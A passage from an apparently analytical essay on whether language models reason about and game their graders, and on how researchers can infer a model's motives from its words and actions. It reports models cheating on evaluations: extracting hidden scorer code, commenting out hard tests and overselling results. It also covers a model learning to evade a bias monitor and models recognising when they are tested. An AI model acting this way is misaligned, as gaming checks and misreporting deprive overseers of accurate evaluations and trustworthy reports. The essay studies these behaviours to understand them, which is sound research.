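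Records of an incident are a good guide to what agents said to one another, but separating these explanations would require knowing what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Investigators could safely rerun the evaluation with a complete description of the scorer in the instructions. Agents that only wanted to understand the scorer should then have no reason to break in, while agents that wanted the answers would still have one. Investigators could also leave an answer key within reach and see whether the agents stop looking once they find it. This is the test of intention that guarantees an outcome and checks whether behaviour changes.

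### What a model's own words are worth

In most of these cases, the evidence about motive is largely text the model wrote. That text can mislead, because a model may think about its grader without writing it down, as Anthropic's measurements suggest, and what it writes may not determine how it acts. In the tests OpenAI examined, it could not tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions. For such reasons, Højmark and colleagues treat written reasoning about graders as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it.

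A more general objection is that experiments on language models often confuse symbols with what they refer to. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would let its developers switch it off, and it answers that it would resist. If the researcher then reports that the model resists being switched off, they are treating a sentence about resisting as if it were the act. The sentence may describe a character in a conversation, and the system that produced it may do nothing when someone tries to switch it off.

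One reply is that we take this shortcut with people all the time. If a new neighbour says she is a dentist, we tell others that she is one, and most research in psychology depends on questionnaires. The shortcut is harmless if our conclusion still follows when we restate the claim precisely ("she says she is a dentist"). This test is sensible, but much of the evidence about metagaming only partly passes it. It is true that the model wrote that it wanted to maximize reward, but this doesn't settle whether it will sacrifice a user's interests for reward. We trust the neighbour partly because we know how people come to say such things and how often they lie, and we know much less about how training produces a model's statements about its motives.

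The objection is weaker when the model is an agent with tools, because its text operates a computer. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the commands that extracted the hidden source code, it was cheating, not describing a character who cheats. The evidence from cheating is therefore more secure than the evidence from interviews, although it shows only what the model did and does not establish its goal.

Words in a model's reasoning may also refer to something other than we expect. Over o3's training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly stood for things that check the model's work from outside the scenario, which OpenAI noticed only after reading many transcripts. METR had earlier remarked that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its evaluation to Redwood Research. OpenAI's analysis suggests another interpretation, because o3 used "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation,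 and in some tests used it more often than "OpenAI". If a model writes that it should satisfy Redwood, we can't assume that it wants to satisfy that organisation. The name may work as a loose description, roughly "whoever is testing me", in which case it would not, in Kaplan's terms, be *of* Redwood Research for the model.

### Why language models are harder than animals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind discuss the same problem for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). They wanted examples of language models deceiving strategically, to test methods for detecting such deception. They concluded that these examples are lacking, because labelling one requires knowing what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer.

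They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. We can test how far up this scale the dog is by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not trying to change the owner's mind.

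The scale also applies to graders. A model's answers may suit its grader simply because training shaped them, because the model learned to add reassuring phrases whenever a prompt looks like a test, or because it works out what this particular grader will check. Smith and colleagues give an example in which the last two are hard to tell apart. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have planned this to fool the monitor, or acquired a reflex without any awareness of the purpose. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but think we would have to investigate to be sure.

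These judgements are harder to make about a language model than about a dog. Language models readily play roles, so if a prompt sets up a story that calls for a liar, the model's false statements may express an intention to deceive or just an understanding of the story. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may be sincere. Finally, biologists can separate inherited behaviour from behaviour learned in an animal's lifetime, but Smith and colleagues see no obvious counterpart to this distinction in the stages of a model's training.

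The devaluation experiments on rats had another advantage. Experimenters knew that a hungry rat needs food, whatever its mental representations, so they could feed the rat and predict what would change if it was pressing the lever to eat. A language model has no comparable need that we can satisfy before a test. We also can't identify a model's goals just by looking at what training optimized. In these transcripts the models write about graders, hidden tests and monitors, but never about lowering a training loss, which would be an odd conscious aim for them.

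One advantage of studying language models rather than animals is that researchers can put a model in many closely related situations, changing one detail at a time, and see how its actions change. Smith and colleagues recommend this, provided that researchers also check how each change affects the model's beliefs.

### Ordinary use

Written metagaming is rare when customers use these models. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. These rates include only cases that a monitor flagged and a person then confirmed. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post, a researcher guessed that comparable traffic from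 around the time of o3 would have shown more. Digital Applied's summary gives a rate of about 3% for awareness of grading in Fable 5 in real deployment. That is a hundred times OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, but the figures come from different models, and the awareness in Fable 5 was almost always visible only inside the network.

Users disagree about how the models behave. One experienced programmer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never cheats in his daily work. Others describe models that oversell their results or comment out difficult tests, particularly when they run alone for hours on a large task. The models may cheat only when they think a task is graded. But tasks that look graded also tend to be long and involve little human contact, and either feature might matter more than any belief about a grader. Another possibility is that developers grade conversational work by broader standards, so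 a model that seeks a grader's approval everywhere has learned to get it in conversations by being helpful.

Some of what users complain about looks more like habit. The same programmer describes telling Claude Fable 5 that its ingratiating mannerisms annoy him. The model can accurately explain why they fail with him, but it keeps using them, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If the model used the mannerisms to please him, it should use them less after being told that they annoy him. It is less clear that this should happen if the model aims to please an imagined grader, who might still like them.

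None of these figures separates out the sessions in which a model had good reason to think that nothing would be graded, though those sessions matter most for understanding what a model wants when its training target is gone. Models probably have some of the information they would need to recognise such sessions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could distinguish real deployment data from synthetic recreations of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for its predecessor. A useful study would take real requests in which pleasing a grader and serving the user call for different answers, as with the frank remark about the failing March test, and compare sessions where the network's activity indicates awareness of a grader with sessions where it doesn't. It would also need to examine what the model believes about the developer, because a model that takes seriously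 the possibility that the developer is monitoring the traffic or planning to train on it still thinks it might be graded, even when the user is a real customer.
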